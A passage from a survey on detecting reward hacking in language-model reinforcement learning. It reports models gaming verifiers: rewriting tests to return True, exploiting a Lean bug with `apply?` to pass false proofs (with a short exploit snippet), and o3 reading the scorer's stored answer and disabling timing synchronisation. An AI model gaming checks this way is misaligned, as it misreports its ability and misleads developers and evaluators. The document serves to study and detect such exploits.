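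After fine-tuning on these examples, the six honest models still had hack rates near zero. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B began exploiting the tests within about 100 steps, and their hack rates peaked at 80–90%. Qwen3-4B and Llama3.2-3B stayed below 20%, and Llama3.1-8B hardly hacked at all.

A second experiment varied the share of hacks among 2,000 examples. Hacking began earlier when the share was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%. Llama3.2-3B eventually reached a hacking rate of about 80% at every share, while Qwen2.5-3B reached only about 19% at the 5% share.

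The examples also seem to have determined which exploit spread. Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained on them, almost always rewrote the test to return True, while Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target number. The fine-tuned models had a near-zero hacking rate before reinforcement learning, so a small evaluation at that point could easily have missed the hacking.

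The best contrary evidence comes from *Investigating reward hacking*, by the non-profit research group EleutherAI. It describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, each with its own faulty verifier, plus a secure verifier for comparison. The problem descriptions contained hints from which a model could in principle work out the exploit. The researchers trained Qwen 3 models, mainly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and tried single and repeated attempts, different mixtures of exploits and different training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the researchers explicitly told them to look for hacks.

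In the illustrated run, the gap between the faulty and secure verifiers' rewards grew a fifth as fast as the reward itself. Many of the "hacks" in that gap were genuine attempts with bugs that the weak tests missed, so even this slow growth overstates how much exploits spread.

EleutherAI then tried seeding exploits by fine-tuning models on 371 examples of 13 exploit types, and tested the models on 13 other types. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. The ability to find exploits and the inclination to use them seem to be separate, and fine-tuning transferred the inclination to new exploits much more readily in GPT-OSS than in Qwen.

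These results conflict with *Countdown-Code* less than they seem to. Most of Khalifa and colleagues' unseeded models didn't hack either. Their seeded models could also use one trick on every problem, whereas EleutherAI spread 26 exploits over its collection. If Li and colleagues are right, the problems where a narrow exploit fails would limit its spread. This is a guess, and EleutherAI's own explanation is that Qwen 3 models tend not to carry hacking over from one problem to another.

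### Model size and length of training

A model can't be rewarded for an exploit it never produces, so whether an exploit spreads depends partly on the model's ability to find it. Qwen 3 4B failed to find many of EleutherAI's exploits, and Llama models were significantly worse at finding them than Qwen models. But size alone is a poor predictor of hacking. In *Countdown-Code*, Qwen2.5-3B reached a hacking rate of about 60% without any seeding, while the much larger Llama3.1-8B resisted hacking even with seeding.

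The effect of training length is easier to reason about. If a model produces an exploit once in 10,000 attempts, a run of 320 rollouts, like those of Moya and colleagues, has about a 3% chance of including it at least once. Egashira and colleagues' runs had 500 steps of 256 rollouts, or 128,000 rollouts, and would include it about 13 times on average. Spread over many hard problems, those 13 might be enough for the exploit to become common.

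Exploits can also appear late in training. According to Gupta and Joshi, reward and real performance diverged at around step 250 in Helff and colleagues' logic task, and near step 450 in a study by Huang and colleagues that used a language model as the verifier. Steps differ in size between studies, so these numbers aren't strictly comparable. Still, a developer who stopped either run at step 200 would have seen little wrong. EleutherAI's negative result doesn't rule out late exploits either, because its researchers say only that they found no high rates of exploitation in any run they could feasibly study.

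### Looking for a trend

When an exploit spreads, accepted answers from late in training differ from earlier ones, and a developer can look for the difference even before knowing what the exploit is. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), for example, models had to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked an action by citing the features of the situation that decided it. There were only 124,416 possible situations, so a program could calculate the true reasons exactly. One flawed verifier checked whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision but didn't penalize irrelevant ones.

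Training against the flawed verifier ended with a score of 0.940 from that verifier, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training against the exact verifier raised the true score to an average of 0.871. The exploit was padding, such as citing eight features when three decided the matter. Within the first third of training, the number of cited features had moved outside the range seen in runs without this kind of flaw. The word count stayed unremarkable, so a monitor that tracked only length would have missed the exploit. The flawed verifier caused damage in all ten replication runs, though the amount varied. The parallel with code and mathematics is loose, because the rewards here were graded and the task was neither. Arunkumar and colleagues call verifiers in those two fields "exact", which somewhat overstates their reliability.

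A behaviour can also become more common because the model is learning to solve problems properly. For example, a model that gets better at programming may start to handle empty lists or write helper functions more often. An increase is therefore only a reason to check the answers that contain the behaviour. Stronger evidence of an exploit is reward that keeps rising while correctness on held-out checks stalls or falls.

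A trend is also visible only while the exploit is spreading. Once nearly every answer passes, the reward is flat and most groups have zero advantage. In another of Arunkumar and colleagues' runs, the verifier checked only whether the model said "allow" or "block". Every rollout soon passed, and 137 of 150 steps gave no learning signal. The reward would look the same if the model had mastered the task. A developer who starts monitoring at this stage needs saved outputs from earlier in the run to see what changed. Hacking can also return after it declines. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which hacking failed, declined and then returned, ending at 99.9% of answers.

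An accepted error that was present before training and doesn't spread leaves no such trend. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong at both the first step and the last, comparing checkpoints won't reveal the errors, and the gap between reward and correctness changes only with the pass rate. Finding these errors requires measuring correctness at some point in the run. An expert who audits 60 random accepted answers from either the beginning or the end would expect to find three wrong ones.

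## What does sudden success on unsolved problems show?

A jump in passes is the easiest trend to notice because every training run already logs passes and fails. The pass rate of a whole run may climb steeply within a few steps, or the model may start to pass most attempts at a problem it had never solved. A jump alone isn't enough to tell whether the model has found an exploit or made a breakthrough.

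A developer can find a jump in a whole run by comparing the average pass rate over the last few steps with the average over, say, the twenty steps before. The difference has to exceed ordinary noise. *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (Ren, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes training two models to write Lean proofs, with 256 problems per step and 32 attempts at each, or 8,192 rollouts. If these were independent and half of them passed, the standard error of the pass rate would be about 0.6 percentage points. But attempts at the same problem tend to pass or fail together. In the extreme case, where all 32 attempts at a problem have the same result, a step contains only 256 independent results and the standard error is about 3 points. A rise of 4 points in one step could therefore easily be noise, while a rise of 20 points that persists is almost certainly real.

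### The surge in LongCat-Flash-Prover

In March 2026 the Chinese company Meituan published *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a report on a 560-billion-parameter model that writes Lean proofs. During reinforcement learning, the model's pass rate on the training problems rose sharply around step 80. The researchers found this suspicious and investigated.

The researchers traced the surge to the verifier, which followed existing open-source evaluation code and checked only that Lean accepted the file and that the theorem in the answer matched the one in the problem. The model could edit everything around the theorem, including by importing libraries and adding definitions and lemmas. Legitimate proofs need some of this freedom, since long ones often rely on helper lemmas, but it also let the model cheat. The researchers identified nine patterns of cheating.

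The researchers repaired the verifier by adding a program that converts each proof into a syntax tree, a structured description of the code, and checks it for components used to cheat. They then resumed training from step 80 with the new reward. To measure the effect, they had two models write proofs for 1,024 training cases: the hacking model from step 100 of the original run and the repaired model from step 96 of the resumed run. They applied the checks cumulatively, adding each one to those before it.

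| Proofs that pass, out of 1,024 | Hacking model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file | 1,003 (97.9%) | 715 (69.8%) |
| The target theorem also matches | 999 (97.6%) | 702 (68.6%) |
| The syntax-tree check also passes | 286 (27.9%) | 499 (48.7%) |

The old verifier accepted 999 of the hacking model's proofs. The new check rejected 713 of those, which puts the hacked share at an estimated 71.4%. The theorem-matching check had caught only 4 proofs, so the model had mostly left the target theorem alone and cheated elsewhere in the file. The old verifier scored the hacking model 29 points higher than the repaired one, but the hacking model produced 213 fewer proofs that passed the new check.

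The new check still rejected 203 of the repaired model's 702 proofs, or 28.9%. One possible reason is that the checkpoint from step 80 had already learned some of the tricks, and 16 steps weren't enough to unlearn them. Another is that the strict check rejects some harmless proofs. Rejected proofs get no reward in the repaired setup, so their share should fall with more training. The 499 accepted proofs may still include tricks that the syntax tree doesn't reveal, because training had rewarded the repaired model for passing this same check.

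A developer who watched only for never-solved problems would probably have missed most of this. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* describes choosing problems for reinforcement learning that earlier models had solved in some attempts but not all. Ren and colleagues likewise kept only problems that their fine-tuned model could solve. This selection avoids wasting rollouts on groups with zero advantage, but it leaves few unsolved problems in the training set. The single-problem signal is therefore more useful for benchmark problems and for hard problems the developer has set aside to retry.

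### The small model that beat the large one

Ren and colleagues tested the 671-billion-parameter and 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on PutnamBench, a collection of problems from an American university mathematics competition, translated into Lean. The large model reasoned in words before writing a proof, and solved 49 of 658 problems with 1,024 attempts at each. The small model wrote its proofs directly and solved 13 problems that the large one had missed, raising the total to 62. This surprising success appeared in a comparison between models, without any published training curve.

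The April 2025 report presented this under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning". Ren and colleagues noticed that the small model often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that turns the size of a set into an ordinary number, and that the large model's proofs didn't contain it. They suggested that the technique helped with problems about finite sets.

Lean users began to doubt this within a day. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat server, one user pointed out that both Putnam proofs printed in the report's appendix contained the command `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing of substance. Jason Rute observed that one of the proofs didn't use most of the problem's assumptions.

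The `apply?` command is a search tool for people who are still writing a proof. It looks through Lean's library for facts that might help and prints suggestions. If none of them finishes the goal, it fills the hole with `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Normally Lean then warns that the theorem uses `sorry`, and a harness can reject it. But DeepSeek used Lean 4.9.0, and in versions up to 4.12.0 the warning could disappear. Thomas Zhu, who did much of the detective work, reduced the bug to a few words:

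```lean
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type*
  apply?
```

This is a supposed proof of `False`, which should be impossible to prove. The second line introduces a type whose level in Lean's hierarchy of types is undetermined. Combined with `apply?`, it made Lean drop the theorem without printing an error, so the kernel never checked it. According to a researcher who had worked on the previous DeepSeek prover, that model's harness relied on Lean's messages, and the new one probably did too. If so, the new harness counted a proof as successful when Lean printed no error.

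Zhu at first thought `Cardinal.toNat` was unrelated to the bug. He changed his mind after more testing, because it can leave a type level undetermined, just as `Type*` does. At least in the first printed proof, `Cardinal.toNat` looked like a mathematical technique but was half of the exploit.

On 5 May, Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counted three known bad proofs: the two Putnam ones and one from miniF2F, a set of mostly school-competition problems. Kripner, Šustr and Straka (2025), in *LeanTree*, also judged the two Putnam proofs incorrect. They suggested that the bug might explain why the small model had beaten the large one on some problems, but offered this only as a possibility. The evidence for different groups of proofs is quite uneven:

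| Proofs | Status |
|---|---|
| Small model, Putnam 2005 A4 and 2007 B4 | confirmed invalid |
| One proof from miniF2F's validation half | confirmed invalid |
| Small model's other Putnam proofs with `Cardinal.toNat` | suspected, number of invalid ones unclear |
| The 49 Putnam proofs submitted for checking | valid in Lean, but two proved misstated problems |

The last row comes from George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard. In June 2025 he ran the 49 proofs through a stricter checker, and all of them passed. While reading them, he found two problems whose Lean versions were much easier than the originals. With those corrected, the count fell to 47 of 657. The official reduction therefore had nothing to do with `apply?`, and most of DeepSeek's reported result held up.

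DeepSeek revised its report that summer. According to users in Jiang's thread, the new version acknowledged that the small model had used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. Nobody there gave a corrected figure for the 13 extra problems or the total of 62, so it's unclear how many of the 13 were genuine.

In the revised results for miniF2F's validation half, one category fell from 18 out of 18 to 17, apparently because of the bad proof. This seems to be weak evidence that the large model had exploited the bug too, though one user inferred as much because the table was labelled with its name. Ren and colleagues had collected these results throughout an earlier stage of training, and the large model's extra attempts added only two problems, both in another category. The earlier stage solved 220 of 244 problems, or 90.2%, exactly the rate they report for a pipeline built around a 7-billion-parameter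 prover, so the bad proof could easily have come from that stage. Accepted proofs from that stage were also added to the fine-tuning data, so a false one may have helped to introduce the exploit, much as the o4-mini examples did in *Countdown-Code*.

### How surprising is six out of eight?

Suppose a model has failed a problem in all of 64 earlier attempts and then passes in 6 of 8. Its true pass probability before the jump may not have been zero, since a rare success can fail to show up in 64 tries. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which 64 straight failures would happen only 5% of the time:

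$$(1-p)^{64} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/64} \approx 0.046$$

At this fairly generous 4.6%, the chance of at least 6 passes in 8 new attempts is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{8}\binom{8}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{8-k} \approx 2.4\times 10^{-7}$$

or about 2 in 10 million. Another calculation avoids the upper bound altogether. If the pass probability never changed and 6 of the 72 attempts passed, every way of placing those 6 passes among the 72 attempts is equally likely. Only 28 of roughly 156 million placements put them all in the last eight, which again makes the chance about 2 in 10 million.

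The result holds up even in a training set with many problems. Among 10,000 problems like this one, all with an unchanged pass probability of 4.6%, the expected number with 6 or more passes in 8 is 0.002. Lowering the threshold to 4 passes raises the expected number of false flags to about 3, and lowering it to 2 raises it to nearly 500. A developer who flags every first success will therefore get a long list of problems on which the model was just lucky.

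The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that only the model's pass probability could have changed. If the time limit, the prompt or the verifier changed as well, the calculation can't identify which change was responsible. It shows that something changed, and an exploit is only one possible explanation.

### Honest jumps

Legitimate learning can look just as sudden. Take a simplified model in which one adjustable number, the log-odds of a pass, determines p for a single problem. If GRPO trains it with very large groups and small steps, p grows at a rate proportional to

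$$\left[p(1-p)\right]^{3/2}$$

Growth is very slow when p is small. On the way from 0.1% to 90%, the model spends about 63% of the time getting to 1%, another 21% getting to 10%, and only 16% on the rest. For much of this time the log would show no passes, since the chance of no pass in 64 attempts is 94% at p = 0.1% and still 53% at 1%. With real groups of 8 or 16 rollouts, the wait is even longer because nearly all early groups contain no pass and so give no signal.

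An exploit that starts out rare follows the same curve as genuine learning, so the two can't be told apart by the shape of the jump on one problem.

The number of problems whose pass rates jump together is more informative. A model usually learns to solve different problems legitimately at different times, so the run's average pass rate should rise fairly smoothly even if the rate on each problem jumps. A trick that works everywhere can raise pass rates across the whole training set at once, as it did in Meituan's run. But some legitimate lessons apply just as widely. A model that learns to put its final answer in the required box, or to stop before it runs out of space, will start passing many problems it could already solve. Such lessons are more likely early in training, so a surge at step 5 is less suspicious than one at step 500.

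The pass rate on training problems can jump without any learning if the mix of problems changes. Suppose a model passes 80% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones. If each training step has equal numbers of both, the overall pass rate is 50%. If the developer makes four-fifths of the problems easy, the same model's pass rate rises to 68%. Developers routinely change the mix. Between rounds of training, Meituan's researchers drop problems that the model has solved in every attempt for two or more rounds, and keep the unsolved ones for later. Ren and colleagues break hard theorems into smaller ones and add these to the training problems, which changes the mix and may also teach the model how to prove the original theorem. Measuring the pass rate on a fixed set of problems removes the effect of the mix.

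Repairs to the harness or the problems can also turn failures into passes. One correct miniF2F proof in Jiang's thread needed almost 18 gigabytes of memory, so it failed on a user's 16-gigabyte laptop but passed on a larger machine. Of the 439 miniF2F proofs that DeepSeek had published, 73 failed when another user switched from Lean 4.9.0 to 4.19.0, mostly because some theorems in Lean's library had new names. A model that uses one version's names would appear to improve suddenly if its harness moved to that version. A problem with a false formal statement normally has no valid proof, so even a perfect model fails it until someone corrects the statement. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* describes replacing faulty benchmark statements with corrected ones. A developer can test for this cause by running saved answers from before the jump through the current harness. If answers that used to fail now pass,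 the harness is at least partly responsible.

Leaked solutions are harder to classify. If a worked solution gets into the training data, the model may reproduce it. The answer is then correct, so it isn't an accepted error, but it is weak evidence of the model's ability. Ren and colleagues found that a public dataset they had used for fine-tuning contained variants of problems from the validation half of ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, so they evaluated only on the other half. Searching the training data for the problem can reveal a leak. So can testing the model on a version with different numbers or names, since a model that memorized the solution will often fail on the changed problem.

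### Telling an exploit from a breakthrough

Once a developer has ruled out the harness, the problem mixture and leaks as causes, the remaining explanations are real learning and an exploit. The developer can start by looking for text that the newly passing answers share, comparing how often each command or phrase appears in them with how often it appeared in earlier passes. In Lean, a plain text search may be enough. Users found `apply?` in only one of DeepSeek's published miniF2F solutions, and that solution was the invalid one.

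But a new technique also leaves a recurring trace. Ren and colleagues correctly spotted the pattern in `Cardinal.toNat` but misinterpreted it. The next step is to find out what the shared element does. In the DeepSeek proofs, replacing `apply?` with an explicit `sorry` made the missing step visible. For a Python solution, the developer could delete the recurring line and check whether the remaining code is still an attempt at the task. An answer that leaves most of the given assumptions unused is also suspicious, as Rute noticed, although some problems contain assumptions that a proof doesn't need.

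A developer can also sort the problems by their pass rate before the jump and compare the gains. A model that has become more skilled usually solves the easier problems first and should still fail the hardest ones fairly often, while an exploit that doesn't depend on the problem passes hard and easy ones alike. Meituan's hacking model passed 97.6% of the cases under the old verifier, which left almost no room for its pass rate to vary with difficulty. Developers had chosen those problems because models solved them only some of the time, so such uniform success should look odd even without a better checker.

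This test would probably have missed the exploit in DeepSeek's small model. Rute was surprised that the model hadn't used `apply?` more widely, since the trick could have "solved" almost anything. Another user guessed that training had stopped before the exploit could become widespread. An exploit that is still uncommon may affect only a few problems, and not necessarily the hardest ones.

A weaker model that beats a stronger one is a further warning. Ren and colleagues tested each model in two modes, one that reasons first and one that writes the proof directly, with these results at 1,024 attempts per problem:

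| Model and mode | PutnamBench, problems solved | ProofNet test half |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, direct | 23 | 24.7% |
| 7 billion, reasoning | 11 | 29.6% |
| 671 billion, direct | 16 | 31.2% |
| 671 billion, reasoning | 49 | 37.1% |

In direct mode, the small model comes last on ProofNet but second on PutnamBench, where it solves 23 problems to the large model's 16 in the same mode, and twice as many as it solves when it reasons first. The difference between 23 and 16 could be chance, and models with different training can have different strengths. The other clues make the case for an exploit much stronger, because the small model's extra successes came with a recurring piece of text that the large model never used.

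Finally, newly solved problems are few compared with all the answers in a training run, so a developer can test them with slower and stricter software. Kripner and colleagues used Lean to recheck every proof their own prover found, and caught 12 incorrect proofs of miniF2F problems that an older version of the Lean REPL, a common interface between Lean and other programs, had accepted. Rute warned that DeepSeek's bad proofs would have passed a simple rebuild in Lean 4.9.0, so repeating a check helps only if the second checker doesn't have the same flaw.

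### Slow exploits and problems already solved

An exploit that spreads gradually may never produce a jump. If its share of all rollouts rises from 1% to 81% over 400 steps, it gains an average of 0.2 percentage points per step, well below the noise in Ren and colleagues' setup. Comparing the latest steps with the previous twenty would show a rise of only a few points at any time. Comparing them with a much earlier checkpoint would show a larger rise, but much legitimate learning would be mixed in with it.

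The signal is even weaker on problems the model can already solve. Suppose a model solves a problem honestly in 7 of 8 attempts and then switches to an exploit that always works. The pass rate rises from 87.5% to 100%, which looks like ordinary improvement, while the share of attempts that use the exploit rises from zero to 100%. If the exploit passes only as often as the honest solutions did, the pass rate doesn't change. The switch may be visible in the answers, for example if the exploit is much shorter than the solution it replaced.

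## What do very short or very fast solutions show?

An exploit skips some of the intended work, so it may produce an unusually short answer or fast program. But "short" can refer to the final answer, the reasoning before it or the number of steps an agent took, while "fast" usually refers to the running time of the submitted program. A solution can be short or fast by one of these measures and not by the others. For example, a model can reason for pages and then submit one line that takes an hour to run.

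### Four different measurements

The length of the final answer is the easiest to measure, in lines or in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Code that returns a stored value needs no algorithm, so solution D in the earlier example, which rewrote its tests, needed only `return 0`. A developer should strip comments and formatting before comparing programs, because these can change the count more than the algorithm does.

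A model may reason less because it has found the answer in the prompt and doesn't need to derive it. A fair comparison uses runs from about the same stage of training and under the same length limit, since training can change how much a model writes on every problem.

For agents, the equivalent is the number of commands and edits. A genuine repair to a software project usually involves finding the fault, changing the code and running the tests, while overwriting a test may take one edit. But searching for an exploit also takes steps, so the count may rise before it falls. Only runs with the same tools and step limit are comparable.

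A program runs faster when it looks up a result instead of computing it. Running times are comparable only if the programs run on the same machine with the same inputs, preferably several times each.

All four depend heavily on the problem. Five lines are enough to reverse a string but suspiciously few for a chess engine, so comparing answers with a global average mostly flags easy problems. It's better to compare an answer with earlier solutions to the same problem that passed an audit or held-out checks. Without those checks, old exploits become part of the baseline. Problems the model has never solved have no such baseline, and GRPO reinforces a lone exploit most strongly on those problems.

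### A threshold for one problem

Suppose the task is to add up the whole numbers up to n that are divisible by 3 or 5, and the largest test uses n = 10 million. A developer has 19 earlier solutions that held-out checks have confirmed. All of them loop through the numbers and take between 0.6 and 1.1 seconds.

One possible rule flags any new solution that is faster than all 19 earlier solutions. If the new solution is another ordinary loop, each of the 20 is equally likely to be the fastest, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. The other rule flags a solution only if it takes less than half the time of the fastest earlier one, here 0.3 seconds.

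Now suppose there are 4,000 new accepted answers to 500 similar problems, each of which has 19 earlier solutions. Of the new answers, 3,940 are ordinary, 40 use a legitimate shortcut and 20 are lookup tables.

| Rule | Ordinary answers flagged | Shortcuts flagged | Lookup tables flagged | Exploits among flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster than all 19 | about 197 | 40 | 20 | 8% |
| Under half the fastest time | close to 0 | 40 | 20 | 33% |

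The stricter rule saves a lot of reading, but it would miss an exploit that saves only a third of the time. Neither rule separates the shortcuts from the lookup tables. This is a legitimate shortcut:

```python
def total(n):
    s = lambda k: k * (n // k) * (n // k + 1) // 2
    return s(3) + s(5) - s(15)
```

The solution adds the multiples of 3 and the multiples of 5 using the formula for 1 + 2 + … + m, then subtracts the multiples of 15, which would otherwise count twice. It finishes in about a microsecond, and so would a table of the expected outputs. Trying a new value of n tells them apart, because the formula still works but the table has no entry for that value.

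Once an auditor has approved the formula, adding it to the baseline lowers the fastest earlier time to a microsecond, so neither rule will flag a lookup table again. A rule based on the median time would still flag lookup tables, but it would also keep flagging the formula. The developer could keep a separate baseline for each known method.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Counting tokens can't show how much of the reasoning the model needed. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, try to measure this with a method called TRACE, short for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation. (The benchmark in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) is also called TRACE, but it is a set of 517 agent runs for testing hack detectors.)

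The method starts from a complete response. It keeps only the first part of the reasoning, inserts markers that end the reasoning and open the answer, and makes the model answer at once. For mathematics, Wang, Joshi and colleagues sampled five answers at each cut, at a temperature (degree of randomness) of 0.7, and recorded the fraction that passed. For code they took one answer at temperature 0 and recorded the fraction of tests it passed, or 1 if it used a planted flaw in the verifier. They repeated this at later and later cuts. If R(t) is the average reward after keeping a fraction t of the reasoning, the TRACE score is the area under the curve:

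$$\text{score} = \int_0^1 R(t)\,dt$$

With invented numbers, two responses might look like this:

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Exploit | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |

A high score means the model could pass early and the later reasoning added little. A response counts as a hack if it scores above the model's average before reinforcement learning.

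Wang, Joshi and colleagues planted two loopholes in mathematics problems and two in programming problems. In mathematics, they either disguised the correct answer as the problem's ID number or made the verifier accept any negative number. In programming, they either put a solution in the prompt, with an instruction not to use it, or made the verifier accept any program that contained the word "else". Their detection sets had 1,498 mathematics problems and 2,297 programming problems. To label a response that might have copied a planted answer or solution, they replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model now failed. For the verifier loopholes, they rechecked the answers with the flaw removed.

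Wang, Joshi and colleagues compared TRACE with language models that monitored the reasoning and judged whether it looked like hacking. The monitor had 72 billion parameters for mathematics and 32 billion for code. They report that TRACE improved on these monitors by more than 65% in mathematics and more than 30% in code. They measured F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of hacks found, and is 1 for a perfect detector. When a single three-billion-parameter model answered problems with and without hints, TRACE scored close to 1.0 in mathematics and the monitor scored roughly 0.7. In code, TRACE reached 0.6 and the monitor scored below 0.1. TRACE also scored above 0.8 in mathematics when only a quarter of the training problems had hints.

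Reasoning length did not help detect hacking in these experiments, because it changed in similar ways whether or not the model was hacking. With the negative-number loophole, one model solved the problem as usual and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. Its reasoning looked normal, but TRACE caught it because its answers were also negative when it was forced to answer early. The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that stopped reasoning altogether when exploiting the "else" loophole. This left TRACE with no reasoning to cut short, though a simple length check would have caught the model.

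In the hint experiments, the "hacked" answers were correct because the model had copied the right answer. These experiments are evidence that TRACE can detect copying, but only the verifier loopholes tested it on wrong answers that the verifier accepted. Wang, Joshi and colleagues also report that TRACE helped a language model discover the ID-number loophole by comparing high-scoring and low-scoring responses. But the prompt they print had already told that model that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning, so it had little left to discover.

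TRACE also adds no new information about correctness, because it only runs the same verifier more often. It assumes that an honest solution needs most of its written reasoning. This assumption fails when a model can produce the answer immediately, guesses from a few options or keeps writing after it has finished. The threshold is too high if the initial model already hacks.

### Later tests of TRACE

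Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, reran TRACE as a baseline for their own method, GRIFT. One of TRACE's two lead authors also worked on this paper, so it isn't a fully independent replication. GRIFT computes how training on each response would change part of the model, sorts the responses into two groups by these changes, and has an expert label 16 responses from each group (a strong language model played the expert). The F1 scores, as percentages, were:

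| Task | TRACE | Reasoning monitor | GRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | about 60 | about 10 | about 80 |
| Multiple-choice logic | about 60 | about 40 | about 80 |
| Mathematics, early in training | at most 53 | at most 43 | 67–77 |

The result for code agrees with the original. The mathematics result is much worse than the near-perfect score above, probably because Wang, Pham and colleagues tested while hacking was still spreading, whereas the original tests began once the hacking model was already earning more reward than an honest one. Poor detection at that earlier stage is a serious weakness if the aim is to catch exploits early. GRIFT, by contrast, did worse once hacking was widespread. Its score fell to 16 at step 20, when over 90% of responses were hacks.

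Wang, Pham and colleagues also used TRACE to choose responses for further fine-tuning. In mathematics, 71% of the responses it selected passed the wrong-hint test. In code, the model fine-tuned on its selection reached 15.4% true accuracy, slightly below the 15.9% from a random selection.

Their figures confirm that raw length is a poor signal. In mathematics, hacked responses were longer than honest ones at step 5, averaging 1,538 characters compared with 1,461, but shorter at step 10, averaging 1,417 compared with 1,496.

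In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a variant that doesn't need a verifier. It checks when the forced answers begin to match the model's own final answer. They gave a small model 50 school mathematics problems, each with and without a hint containing the answer, and looked for the first cut in the reasoning at which at least four of five forced answers matched. The median was 73% of the way through the reasoning without the hint and 3% with it. The model reached this point later without the hint on 43 of the 50 problems.

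Comparing runs of the same problem removes the effect of difficulty, which a global average can't do. But the hint stayed in the prompt at every cut, so early agreement might show only that the answer was available, whether or not the model relied on it in the original run. Easy problems produced early agreement in both conditions. The variant also can't distinguish an exploit from any other answer the model was confident in from the start.

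Both methods take a lot of compute. Sampling five answers at each of ten cuts adds 50 answers per response, or about 200,000 for a training step with 4,096 rollouts. In practice, a developer would probably test a small sample of responses, or only those that another signal has already flagged.

### Kernels that ran too fast

Running time has a better record than length as a sign of exploits, mainly in work on GPU kernels. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that wrote kernels supposedly 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, says that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and reported a memory exploit that let the system avoid the correctness check in some cases. Sakana AI acknowledged this in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer"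 Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, and apologised. It also said that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks.

That September, the company's researchers published *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a new system on 200 KernelBench tasks and found fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. When they excluded the tasks with loopholes, the average speedup fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times. Most of the apparent improvement had therefore come from flawed tasks, though the remaining gain may well be real.

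METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes similar behaviour by OpenAI's model o3. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, asked o3 to write a fast kernel. The submitted code instead searched the running program for the correct answer the scorer had already computed and returned it. It also switched off the synchronisation that makes the timer wait for the GPU to finish, so it seemed to take almost no time. Another submission returned an object that tested as equal to anything it was compared with, and the scorer marked it correct after roughly 0 milliseconds of work.

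Stored results are another common cause. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports early speedups of over 1,000 times that occurred because the harness reused its inputs, so the kernel could return the output saved from the first run. Lin and colleagues found programs that recognised a repeated input by its memory address, so their harness moves the data by 256 bytes before each timed run.

A minimum running time like the one Lin and colleagues calculate can expose such cases even without earlier solutions. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* calculates one for multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on Nvidia's H100 chip. This takes about 137 billion operations, and the chip can do at most 990 trillion per second, so the minimum is 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds, so arithmetic sets the limit. A kernel timed at 0.05 milliseconds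 can't have done the full multiplication in the measured time, but one timed at 0.2 milliseconds might still be an exploit.

### Running time when speed earns nothing

Speed was part of the reward or score in all these kernel cases. METR also tested models on speeding up a fine-tuning script, and BlueDot quotes that task's scoring rule as the logarithm of the running time in seconds. Exploits that cut the time further scored better, so the worst ones tended to rank at the top. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a review of Sakana AI's archive that took advantage of this. For each of 59 problems, the reviewers started with the fastest supposedly correct kernel and rejected exploits until they found a kernel they could accept.

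Under an ordinary pass/fail reward, a program that meets the time limit gains nothing by running faster, so exploits may be less extreme. Only the running-time check still applies, because a developer can time accepted programs and look for implausible results. METR checked for anomalously high scores on its graded tasks. Many of its other tasks had binary scores, so it used a language model to search those runs instead. Even in one set of runs on graded tasks, the language model found two hacks that the score check missed, and missed one that the score check found. METR says that both methods have very high false-positive rates.

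Some pass/fail tests include speed. The benchmark in *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* passes a change to a codebase only if the code stays correct and reaches at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. This gives a model a reason to make its exploit fast enough to pass, but no faster.

The inputs also have to be large enough for differences in speed to show. In the original KernelBench, applying ReLU took 0.013 milliseconds, so the fixed cost of starting a kernel could hide most of the difference between good and bad code. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged the task until it took 6.97 milliseconds. Small Python exercises have the same problem, because starting Python usually takes far longer than either sorting three numbers or looking up the answer in a table.

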